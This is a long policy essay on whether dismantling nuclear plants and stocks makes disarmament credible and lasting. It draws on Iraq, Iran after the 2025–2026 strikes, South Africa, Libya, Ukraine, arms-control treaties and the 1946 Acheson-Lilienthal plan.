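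Iraq never rebuilt these programmes. After the American and British invasion of March 2003, a search team of more than a thousand people, the Iraq Survey Group, found some old chemical shells but no significant stocks and no revived nuclear programme. It concluded that Saddam had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, but that Iraq's ability to do so had decayed since 1991. The programmes had stayed dismantled for 12 years under a government that never freely agreed to dismantle them and still wanted the weapons. Consent is therefore not always necessary. In Iraq, inspectors with wide rights of access and sanctions that cut off money and parts seem to have largely substituted for it.

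Outsiders did not know how well the dismantlement in Iraq had worked. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove what was gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it could have a bomb within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad, or between 2007 and 2009 if it made its own. Inspectors returned that November and found no sign of a revived programme, but the invasion began before they had finished.

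### Two attacks and a memorandum

Until June 2025 inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, although Iran had long since abandoned the limits of the 2015 deal. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The agency did estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

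Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. By January 2026, a satellite image showed a new roof over a ruined building at Natanz. Iran may have been rebuilding, or it may only have wanted to salvage equipment out of view of satellites.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had publicly declared that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. It mainly hit conventional military targets, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

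In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials who read the draft to journalists said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived sanctions without ending them permanently. The memorandum left the future of the nuclear programme as a whole to later talks. The two sides disagreed at once about inspection. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal.

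American strikes resumed on 7 July, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over, but neither government formally cancelled the memorandum. By 7 December talks had stalled, the United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

### How long Iran would need

The published estimates range from a few months to two years, partly because they measure different things. Middle East Eye (2026) reports American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, which Reuters had obtained from unnamed sources. The Washington Times (2026) reports two estimates of the delay to the programme. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* summarises the estimate that the nuclear analysts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis gave after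 the June 2025 strikes.

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, before June 2025 | Time to make the material and build one bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Delay to the programme | A few months |
| Michael McCaul, Republican congressman, summer 2025 | Delay to the programme | 1 to 2 years |
| Acton and Lewis, after the June 2025 strikes | Time to build one weapon | Within a year |
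| US intelligence agencies, summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | Time to make the material and build one bomb | 9 to 12 months |

An increase from 3–6 months to 9–12 months is a delay of three to nine months, so the intelligence agencies' figures roughly agree with each other and with Acton and Lewis. McCaul's figure looks very different, but it could be right if he meant the whole industrial programme. CSIS points out that building one weapon would take less time than restoring everything.

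The difference is large because Iran had already done nearly all the enrichment. By a rough calculation, enriching enough of the 60 per cent uranium to 90 per cent for one bomb takes about 60 units of separative work, little more than 1 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. One cascade of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges could do that in about a month. Destroying thousands of centrifuges therefore hardly delays a first bomb if Iran can still reach the uranium and has one hidden cascade. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal and make the weapon, and those steps probably account for most of the 9 to 12 months.

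Nobody outside Iran has checked the facts behind the estimates. According to CSIS, the main unknowns are the fate of the uranium, the damage to the centrifuges and how much equipment Iran moved before the bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, according to Ynet. The uranium is stored as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly think that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

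The same institute gives more weight to the people and buildings needed to make the weapon itself. In May 2026 it concluded that the strikes had done major damage to this work and killed key personnel (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). If weapon-making is the bottleneck, damage here would matter most, yet the American agencies left their estimate unchanged that month. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, took a middle position in November, judging that the strikes had delayed Iran significantly but left it the resources to rebuild (Cohen, 2026, *The threat from Isfahan*).

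Politics also affects these figures. Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job two months after the agency's much lower estimate leaked. Iranian officials, by contrast, have an interest in appearing able to recover. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in December that domestic expertise would let the country rebuild the damaged installations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

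### The loss of inspection

Since June 2025 the IAEA has inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. Its guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, and it has not been able to check Iran's for a year and a half. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November that no technical obstacle prevented access to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

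The agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it for the first time the next day, but the bombing began that day. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe that the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

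Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out. It says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it wants assurances that its information will stay confidential, especially since the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the programme (AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). These reasons would suit a government with something to hide, but they are also plausible, because an inspection report on where equipment survived would help an attacker choose targets. The four Western powers called Iran's behaviour stonewalling, but one of them is still bombing Iran, which makes their demand harder to meet.

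### The wish to rebuild

Force seems to have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb in 1981. The evidence for Iran is still indirect. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that Iran may now want nuclear weapons more, to deter further attacks. American intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that the renewed strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a weapon, but such evidence would be harder to find while inspectors are shut out.

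Comparing bombed plants with voluntarily dismantled ones can mislead, because governments bomb the plants of states that seem determined to have a weapon, while states that dismantle voluntarily have often already lost interest. The bombed states would probably rebuild more often however their plants were shut down. Consent does not guarantee that a plant stays closed either, since North Korea agreed to disable Yongbyon and later restarted it.

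Force seems to have ended Syria's suspected reactor project. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again. It had no known stock of bomb material and appears to have relied heavily on North Korean help, so one raid destroyed most of its capacity.

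### Whether delay is enough

Supporters of military action can accept nearly all of this and still argue that delay is valuable in itself, because a government may fall or change its mind, or an unrelated event may intervene. Iraq's slower route to a bomb was still unfinished when it invaded Kuwait and brought on the war that ended the programme. Islamic State took control of the area around the destroyed Syrian reactor in 2014. On this argument, an attacker does not need to destroy a programme permanently, and can strike again if the other side rebuilds.

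The argument is sound but incomplete, because the strikes helped only if they delayed a bomb by more than they delayed the discovery of an attempt to build one. Suppose Iran had needed five months to make a bomb before the strikes, and monthly inspections would have revealed the attempt after one month. Other governments would have had four months to respond. If Iran now needs 11 months but they notice only after eight, they have three. On these invented figures, the strikes added six months to the work but cut the warning by one month. Satellites and spies may detect an attempt sooner, and Israel has shown that it knows a great deal about Iran's programme.

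Further strikes face the same difficulty, because the attacker must first find each target. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. In Iran the attackers also have to consider Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

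Delay is therefore worth most where an attack destroys the bottleneck and leaves little stock or skill behind, as in Syria. It is worth less in Iran, where the enriched uranium probably survived and many of the engineers did too. In October Vice-President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war. Inspectors would need access to the plants to confirm any such reduction.

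## Why anyone should believe a state that disarms

If Iran agreed to cut its enrichment capacity, inspectors could count the centrifuges it destroyed, but they could not tell Washington whether Iran would rebuild them in five years, or tell Tehran whether the bombing would resume. Each government would have to rely on the other's promise, even though the other might later gain by breaking it.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

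The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper cannot rely on this because the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to a crime of his own, which would give the kidnapper something to hold over him. Companies benefit in a similar way because people can sue them, since few people would lend money to a firm they could not take to court.

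No court can reliably enforce promises between governments. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that this is one reason two states may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to restraint later, so a rival may attack before the balance of power shifts further. A promise not to rearm has the same weakness, because a government may make it sincerely and then face a new threat or lose power to someone who never wanted the promise.

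In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its commitments believable. It can sink costs by spending resources that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Fearon's example is mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later only if it breaks its word. A leader does this by making a public pledge, because voters may punish him if he backs down.

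Dismantling plants makes a promise to disarm more credible by showing what a government intends now and by making it more expensive to rearm later. Suppose, in invented units, that rearming is worth 10 to a government and would cost 2 while its plants are standing. It would gain 8 by breaking its promise, so no rival should believe it. If it spends 3 on demolition and this raises the cost of rearming to 12, breaking the promise would leave it 2 worse off. The 3 is a sunk cost that a government planning to rearm soon would have been foolish to pay, so it is evidence of present intentions. The higher cost of rearming also constrains later governments, whatever they intend.

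A severe crisis could still undo the commitment. If a war scare raised the value of a weapon from 10 to 30, the same government would rebuild despite the cost. It would hesitate more if rebuilding took years, because a weapon that arrives after the crisis ends is worth much less. Long rebuilding times therefore help make promises credible in a crisis, when the cost of rebuilding alone would not.

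Some gestures cost a state little and barely limit what it can do later, as when North Korea blew up its cooling tower at Yongbyon. The Soviet Union incurred no cost and accepted no effective limit when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the following year it set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed biological weapons.

Demolition also has an advantage over legal penalties, which other governments must impose. A state that has demolished its plant has to pay for a new one whether or not anyone else reacts. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty supports this argument. Washington believed that Russia had begun testing forbidden missiles as early as 2008, but did not withdraw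 until 2019.

### What the disarming state gives away

Fearon also considered bargains over things that are sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory from Finland, including islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared that conceding it would put the Soviet Union in a better position to demand more. They lost the war that followed and had to give up more land than Stalin had first demanded.

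A weapons programme gives a state similar bargaining power. Once the state has dismantled it, the governments that offered trade, aid or security in return have less reason to keep their promises. The more thoroughly a state disarms, the more credible its own promise becomes and the less it can do if others break theirs. Iran kept its spare centrifuges in storage under the 2015 deal, so it could respond when the United States withdrew in 2018. Destroying them would have reassured Iran's rivals more, but made its response slower and more expensive.

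Campbell Craig, who teaches international politics at Cardiff University, applies this reasoning to the last two or three nuclear powers in a disarming world. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and an advanced state could rebuild them quickly. He thinks none of these powers would disarm irreversibly while a rival might have kept a few warheads, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. He concludes that complete disarmament is impossible without radical global political change.

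He also points out that nuclear powers have attacked Libya, Iraq and Ukraine, all of which had given up nuclear projects. But no nuclear power attacked South Africa, Brazil, Argentina, Belarus or Kazakhstan after they gave up weapons or weapons programmes. A government deciding whether to disarm would want to know which group it was likely to join, which depends mainly on its neighbours.

### South Africa

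South Africa built six simple nuclear bombs in the 1980s, each with roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after he took office in 1989. Workers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991 and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, without mentioning that it had ever had any. De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament in March 1993, after officials had shredded the bomb designs.

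Disarming was a sacrifice for the government, but it could not reassure anyone else because nobody else could see it. For more than a year, IAEA inspectors checked the country's uranium without being told what it had been for. The figures for the enrichment plant did not quite balance, so some bomb material might have been unaccounted for.

After the announcement, South Africa offered the inspectors access to any site and let them interview former staff. They worked through the enrichment plant's old operating records, examined leftover bomb parts, and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. They found no sign that the country had kept back any uranium. The government had destroyed the bomb designs but kept most of the plant's records, which were far more useful for checking this.

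Some observers suspect that de Klerk's government mainly wanted to keep the bomb from the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win the first democratic election. If so, disarming constrained his successors more than him. But the ANC also opposed nuclear weapons, and the governments it has led since 1994 have kept to the decision to disarm.

South Africa has also kept the uranium. Outside estimates put the stock at roughly 200 kilograms, which would be enough for about seven bombs by the IAEA's planning figure if all of it is weapons grade. South Africa used some of the original stock to make medical isotopes and has refused American requests to give up the rest. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, explains that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as taking the material out of military hands and putting it under international safeguards. She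 argues that giving up the uranium and the right to enrich more would require coordinated steps by the states that still have nuclear weapons.

Storing enriched uranium under safeguards is among the easier disarmament steps to undo, and South Africa's old bomb design was about the simplest there is. South Africa could probably rebuild a bomb sooner than a country that had to enrich its own uranium first. Other governments still show little concern that it will rearm. Their confidence seems to rest much less on how hard rebuilding would be than on inspection, the change of government and the lack of an enemy that would make a bomb useful.

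### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and components, including centrifuge parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March a ship took most of the remaining equipment, about 1,000 tonnes. Because this equipment had left the country, Libya could not reinstall it, whereas North Korea later reinstalled equipment it had kept.

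The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. It did not promise to defend Gaddafi's government, and he complained that the rewards were meagre. In late 2009, with little else left to withhold, Libya delayed its last shipment of highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in used reactor fuel, and left the casks lightly guarded at its Tajoura research centre for a month. Diplomatic cables leaked later link the delay to Gaddafi's complaints.

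An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces attacked the rebels. The UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and American, British and French strikes began on 19 March. NATO then took over the campaign, which lasted until rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

On 22 March 2011 a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with talk of security guarantees and better relations, then attacked it. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency named Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who fell after they had lost or given up their nuclear programmes. In April 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said he had the "Libya model" in mind for North Korea, meaning a quick handover of equipment. North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Kye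 Gwan, rejected the comparison. When Vice-President Mike Pence repeated it, another senior North Korean diplomat, Choe Son Hui, insulted him in a public statement, and Trump briefly called off his summit with Kim Jong Un.

These statements are weak evidence of why North Korea wanted the bomb, since it had already tested two nuclear devices before the bombing of Libya began. Its officials would have looked for reasons to keep their weapons in any case. But other governments can see the force of the argument. In 2003 Libya had centrifuge parts in crates and was years from a bomb, so Gaddafi gave up only a chance of having a deterrent by 2011. The governments that intervened did so because of his attacks on his own people, and they could say that they had broken no promise to protect him, which a ruler considering the same bargain might find even less reassuring.

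### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory. Whether it ever controlled them is disputed. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles immediately. But the troops who guarded them came under Ukrainian administration, and Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. Some specialists thought Ukraine's engineers could have gained full control in a year or two. Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes how Ukraine's leaders claimed to own the weapons as heirs to the Soviet state while promising to give them up.

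Ukraine had a stock of nuclear warheads but lacked most of the capacity to make and maintain them. It had no plant for enriching uranium, separating plutonium or making pits, and it relied on Russia for warhead maintenance. To keep a working arsenal, it would have needed to build a new weapons complex during an economic collapse, against the wishes of Washington and Moscow. Ukraine gave up less than the common description "the world's third-largest arsenal" suggests, but still something its rivals badly wanted.

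In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors and American money for dismantling. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Their promise to seek Security Council action applied only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. American officials insisted on calling the promises "assurances", because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The last warheads left in 1996.

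Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, and Russia's foreign minister did not take part. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, although the memorandum did not oblige them to.

Other states kept the promises that Ukraine could enforce. Russia delivered the fuel while the warheads were still leaving, so Ukraine could have stopped the trains if the deliveries had stopped. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to last for decades, but by 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because no Western guarantee would hold Russia back. He was right about the guarantees, but it is less clear that Ukraine could have kept the weapons, because trying to seize full control of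 them might have provoked the attack they were supposed to prevent.

A state giving up a capability can reduce the risk that the other side will go back on the deal by asking for things that are as hard to take back as what it gives, such as cash, delivered fuel or a finished power station. It can also trade in small steps, so that neither side ever gives much more than it has received. But a deal made in small steps can stop halfway, as it did at Yongbyon.

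### Agreements with a way out

Governments more often protect themselves by keeping the right to leave. In *The Irreversibility Paradox*, Rodgers and Williams (2023) compare how states balanced lasting restraint against freedom to respond to new threats in six agreements: the Biological Weapons Convention, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1991 pledges by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, the US-Russian plutonium agreement, New START and the Iran deal.

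Most arms treaties have nearly the same withdrawal clause as the NPT. Such clauses help governments win support at home. Senator Sam Nunn urged President Reagan to insist on one in the 1987 missile treaty because Nunn feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day force the United States to bring its missiles back. In December 2001 the United States gave notice under a similar clause that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

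Rodgers and Williams conclude that more flexible agreements last longer because they are easier to accept at home and can survive political change. Their cases support this only weakly. By their own account, only the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and working relatively well, though the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades. New START, which had an end date and flexible counting rules, lasted 15 years, while the 1987 missile treaty, which had no end date and banned a whole class of missile, lasted 31 years. Nearly all the treaties have a withdrawal clause, so the clause can't explain why some outlived others.

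A state can keep the legal right to leave a treaty and still have nothing to put back into service on the day it leaves. A nervous government may find this combination the most acceptable, since it keeps its legal freedom while its rivals gain warning time. The analyst Pavel Podvig, whom Rodgers and Williams interviewed, thinks limits on making bomb material have lasted because nobody needed more of it, not because of formal agreements or inspections. A state's needs can change greatly, as Ukraine's did between 1994 and 2014.

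The 1991 pledges were the loosest of the six. Bush and Gorbachev made them within weeks of each other, after an attempted coup in Moscow had raised fears about the safety of Soviet weapons. Both countries made large cuts very quickly, but they had signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, so neither could check what the other had done. By 2023 the State Department judged that Russia's forces were "inconsistent" with its pledges.

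### Stopping nuclear tests while keeping the means to resume

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons but stated the conditions under which it might resume, an arrangement that amounts to conditional reversibility. Ritchie examines this arrangement in his study of the American weapons complex. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, and President Clinton extended it the following year. In 1995 he backed a treaty banning all test explosions, on the conditions that the laboratories would stay open, the government would keep a basic ability to test, and he would consider leaving the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries could no longer vouch for a vital type of warhead.

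Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect. The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted anyway, although the country's ability to resume testing turned out to be much weaker than official policy required.

The option to resume testing made the halt easier for the laboratories and the military to accept, and it gave the United States a way to respond if Russia or China tested first. But the United States would probably lose more than its rivals if testing resumed generally, because it has conducted more than 1,000 tests, over 20 times as many as China. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. This gives the United States little reason to resume testing, which makes it easier for other countries to accept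 that it keeps the option.

A state's ability to resume a weapons activity is harder for others to live with when they don't know what would trigger it. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter.

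Another difficulty is that other countries may fail to detect very small nuclear tests. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the experiment imitated the kind of secret test China is alleged to be conducting.

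Pilat suggested in *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that the five recognised nuclear powers could formally declare that they will not test nuclear weapons, and back this up by visiting one another's sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that the Trump administration is pressing China to agree to similar mutual visits to nuclear sites. Visits to test sites would also show each country how ready the other was to resume testing.

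### When openness is dangerous

Visits can worry the host for reasons unrelated to cheating. In Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the central argument is that inspection intrusive enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack the state that admits it. Their model has two states. B might secretly arm, and A can respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If they agree on limits, both save the cost of arming and fighting, and A can use part of the saving to reward B for keeping its word. Leaving out their allowance for the fact that future gains count for less than present ones, B keeps its word if:

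(chance that A finds out) × (reward B would lose) ≥ (chance that the attempt works) × (gain from being armed) − (cost of the attempt)

Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon in a given period, and A finds out at once if it succeeds. If it fails, A's spies have a 5 per cent chance of noticing, so the total chance that A finds out is 14.5 per cent. If discovery means losing a reward worth 10, B's expected loss is 1.45. If being armed is worth 20 and the attempt costs 0.3, B's expected gain is 1.7, which is more than the expected loss, so B cheats. If inspectors noticed 30 per cent of failed attempts, the chance of discovery would rise to 37 per cent and B's expected loss to 3.7, and B would keep the agreement.

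But the inspectors also see bases, roads, guards and perhaps the leader's movements. If A would gain 60 from keeping the agreement, and attacking B would gain it 50 before the inspections but 65 after them, the inspections make attacking A's better choice. A could ask for a larger share in return for staying peaceful, but that would reduce the reward that keeps B honest. When no level of inspection satisfies both governments, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one.

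Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the obstruction then convinced others that he was hiding weapons. Iraq's belief had some basis, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iran makes a similar complaint today about what its attackers could learn from IAEA reports.

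Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The governments had more success in limiting battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that Iraq after the Gulf War, the interwar powers and the Cold War superpowers account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Because these three cases were chosen for their importance, they cannot show how often the problem blocks agreement elsewhere.

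In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman examines when rivals accept the risk. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival's intentions harder to read. A government that is sure its rival will cheat does not bother to negotiate, but once it is less sure, it may take a chance if it gets intrusive inspection. She opens with the 1987 missile treaty, which came as American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

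Dismantlement can ease the trade-off between openness and security. Inspectors who confirm that a plant is gone learn little that would help an attacker, because the site is no longer worth attacking. Monitoring a working plant, by contrast, requires repeated visits to a site the owner may want to protect. The trade-off returns when a rival suspects secret plants, because inspectors may then have to search military bases and laboratories.

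Dual-use technology makes intrusive inspections more common. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology matter most for limiting it: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely, and when the technology is widely used, closer inspection exposes more that the owner wants to keep private. Both features made battleships easy to limit but make biological weapons hard to limit.

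## Whether slower rebuilding makes rivals safer

A government that does not fully trust a rival's promise to stay disarmed may still accept it if the rival would need a long time to rebuild and could not do so in secret. This idea is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was its leading scientist.

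### The plan of 1946

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that inspection alone could not stop nations from building bombs as long as each ran its own plants. They reasoned that inspectors would have to judge what the owner of a legal mine or reactor meant to do with it. They proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and research on explosives. Nations could run safer reactors under licence.

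Under this plan, a nation that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it wanted the uranium for, so other nations would not have to wait for evidence of a bomb before responding. The consultants called such a violation a "red light".

The consultants accepted that no international guard could stop a country from seizing the agency's plants on its own soil. They therefore wanted to spread the plants and stocks among nations to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, the other countries could take over the plants on theirs.

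Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on a war. A country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. The group assumed in both cases that the agency kept its stocks small and in forms hard to use in bombs.

One way to slow rebuilding was denaturing, or mixing the explosive material with another isotope that made it much less useful in a bomb. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, carried a statement by 12 scientists from the wartime bomb project. They thought that building a plant to undo the mixing, and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs, would take one to three years. But they warned against counting on even one year unless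 there was good reason to believe that no such plant already existed.

Fetter (1998) points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that every nuclear fuel cycle involves fresh or used fuel from which a state can extract weapons material by fairly simple chemistry.

The plan never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946, with added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Moscow also had reason to doubt the plan because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that the United States would keep the existing plants on its soil during the transition and would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

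### The argument and its objections

The plan involved little dismantling, but it relied on warning and response, as the modern case for dismantling plants also does. That case has four premises:

1. Dismantling a state's plants and stocks lengthens the time it would need to rebuild.
2. The longer rebuilding takes, the likelier others are to notice before the state finishes.
3. Governments that notice in time can respond and deny the state any lasting benefit.
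4. A state that expects such a response is less likely to try.

If all four are true, slower rebuilding makes rivals safer.

Dismantling plants does not delay rearmament if a state has hidden as many warheads as it wants, or enough material to make them. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, writes that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. Fetter concludes that no inspection system could rule out a dozen or even a hundred hidden bombs. In 1992 the CIA estimated that Russia had 30,000 warheads, give or take 5,000.

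Fetter would begin checking long before anyone reaches zero. Each nuclear power would declare the history of every warhead, which others could compare with old satellite pictures. It would also put a numbered tag on each warhead, so that any untagged one would be proof of cheating. Fetter still thinks some doubt would remain. But a hidden stock is less useful to a state with no plants, because the state cannot add to it without first rebuilding its industry.

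Civilian industry also limits how long demolition can delay rearmament. Fetter estimates that any state with a substantial nuclear industry could make weapons in less than a year, and perhaps in a few months. Demolishing military plants therefore cannot delay rearmament for longer than the civilian route would take. Closing or internationalising the most dangerous civilian plants would lengthen the delay, but few governments want to do it.

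Slower rebuilding gives rivals more warning only if they can detect the work. Fetter notes that American intelligence could not identify the specific sites of weapons development in Iraq, South Africa or North Korea, but was much better at detecting fissile material production. An extra year spent building an enrichment plant therefore gives others many more chances to notice than an extra year spent designing a bomb in an office. Even large-scale cheating can go unnoticed for years, as illegal CFC-11 production did.

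*The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* points out that a state that has to rebuild several things could be noticed rebuilding any of them. It might hide one small plant, but it would be harder to hide a mine, an enrichment plant, a metal workshop and the recruitment of staff for all of them. This is a better argument than that of Barnard and colleagues, who believed that the whole effort, from the mine to the bomb, would be too large to hide. They were thinking of the huge plants of their own time, and a modern centrifuge plant is much smaller.

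Governments that notice a violation may still do nothing. France did not use force when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the United States waited about a decade before leaving the missile treaty it believed Russia was violating. Early evidence is usually ambiguous, and sanctions or war would harm the countries that respond. Fetter also worries that frightened governments could react hastily to evidence that turns out to be wrong, so he wants inspectors to have time to investigate before anyone acts.

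Slower rebuilding gives rivals more time to respond. A government with two years rather than two weeks can check its evidence, persuade its allies and try sanctions before it considers force, instead of having to choose between attacking on a suspicion and doing nothing. But extra time doesn't make a government willing to act, and some governments will use it only to put off a decision.

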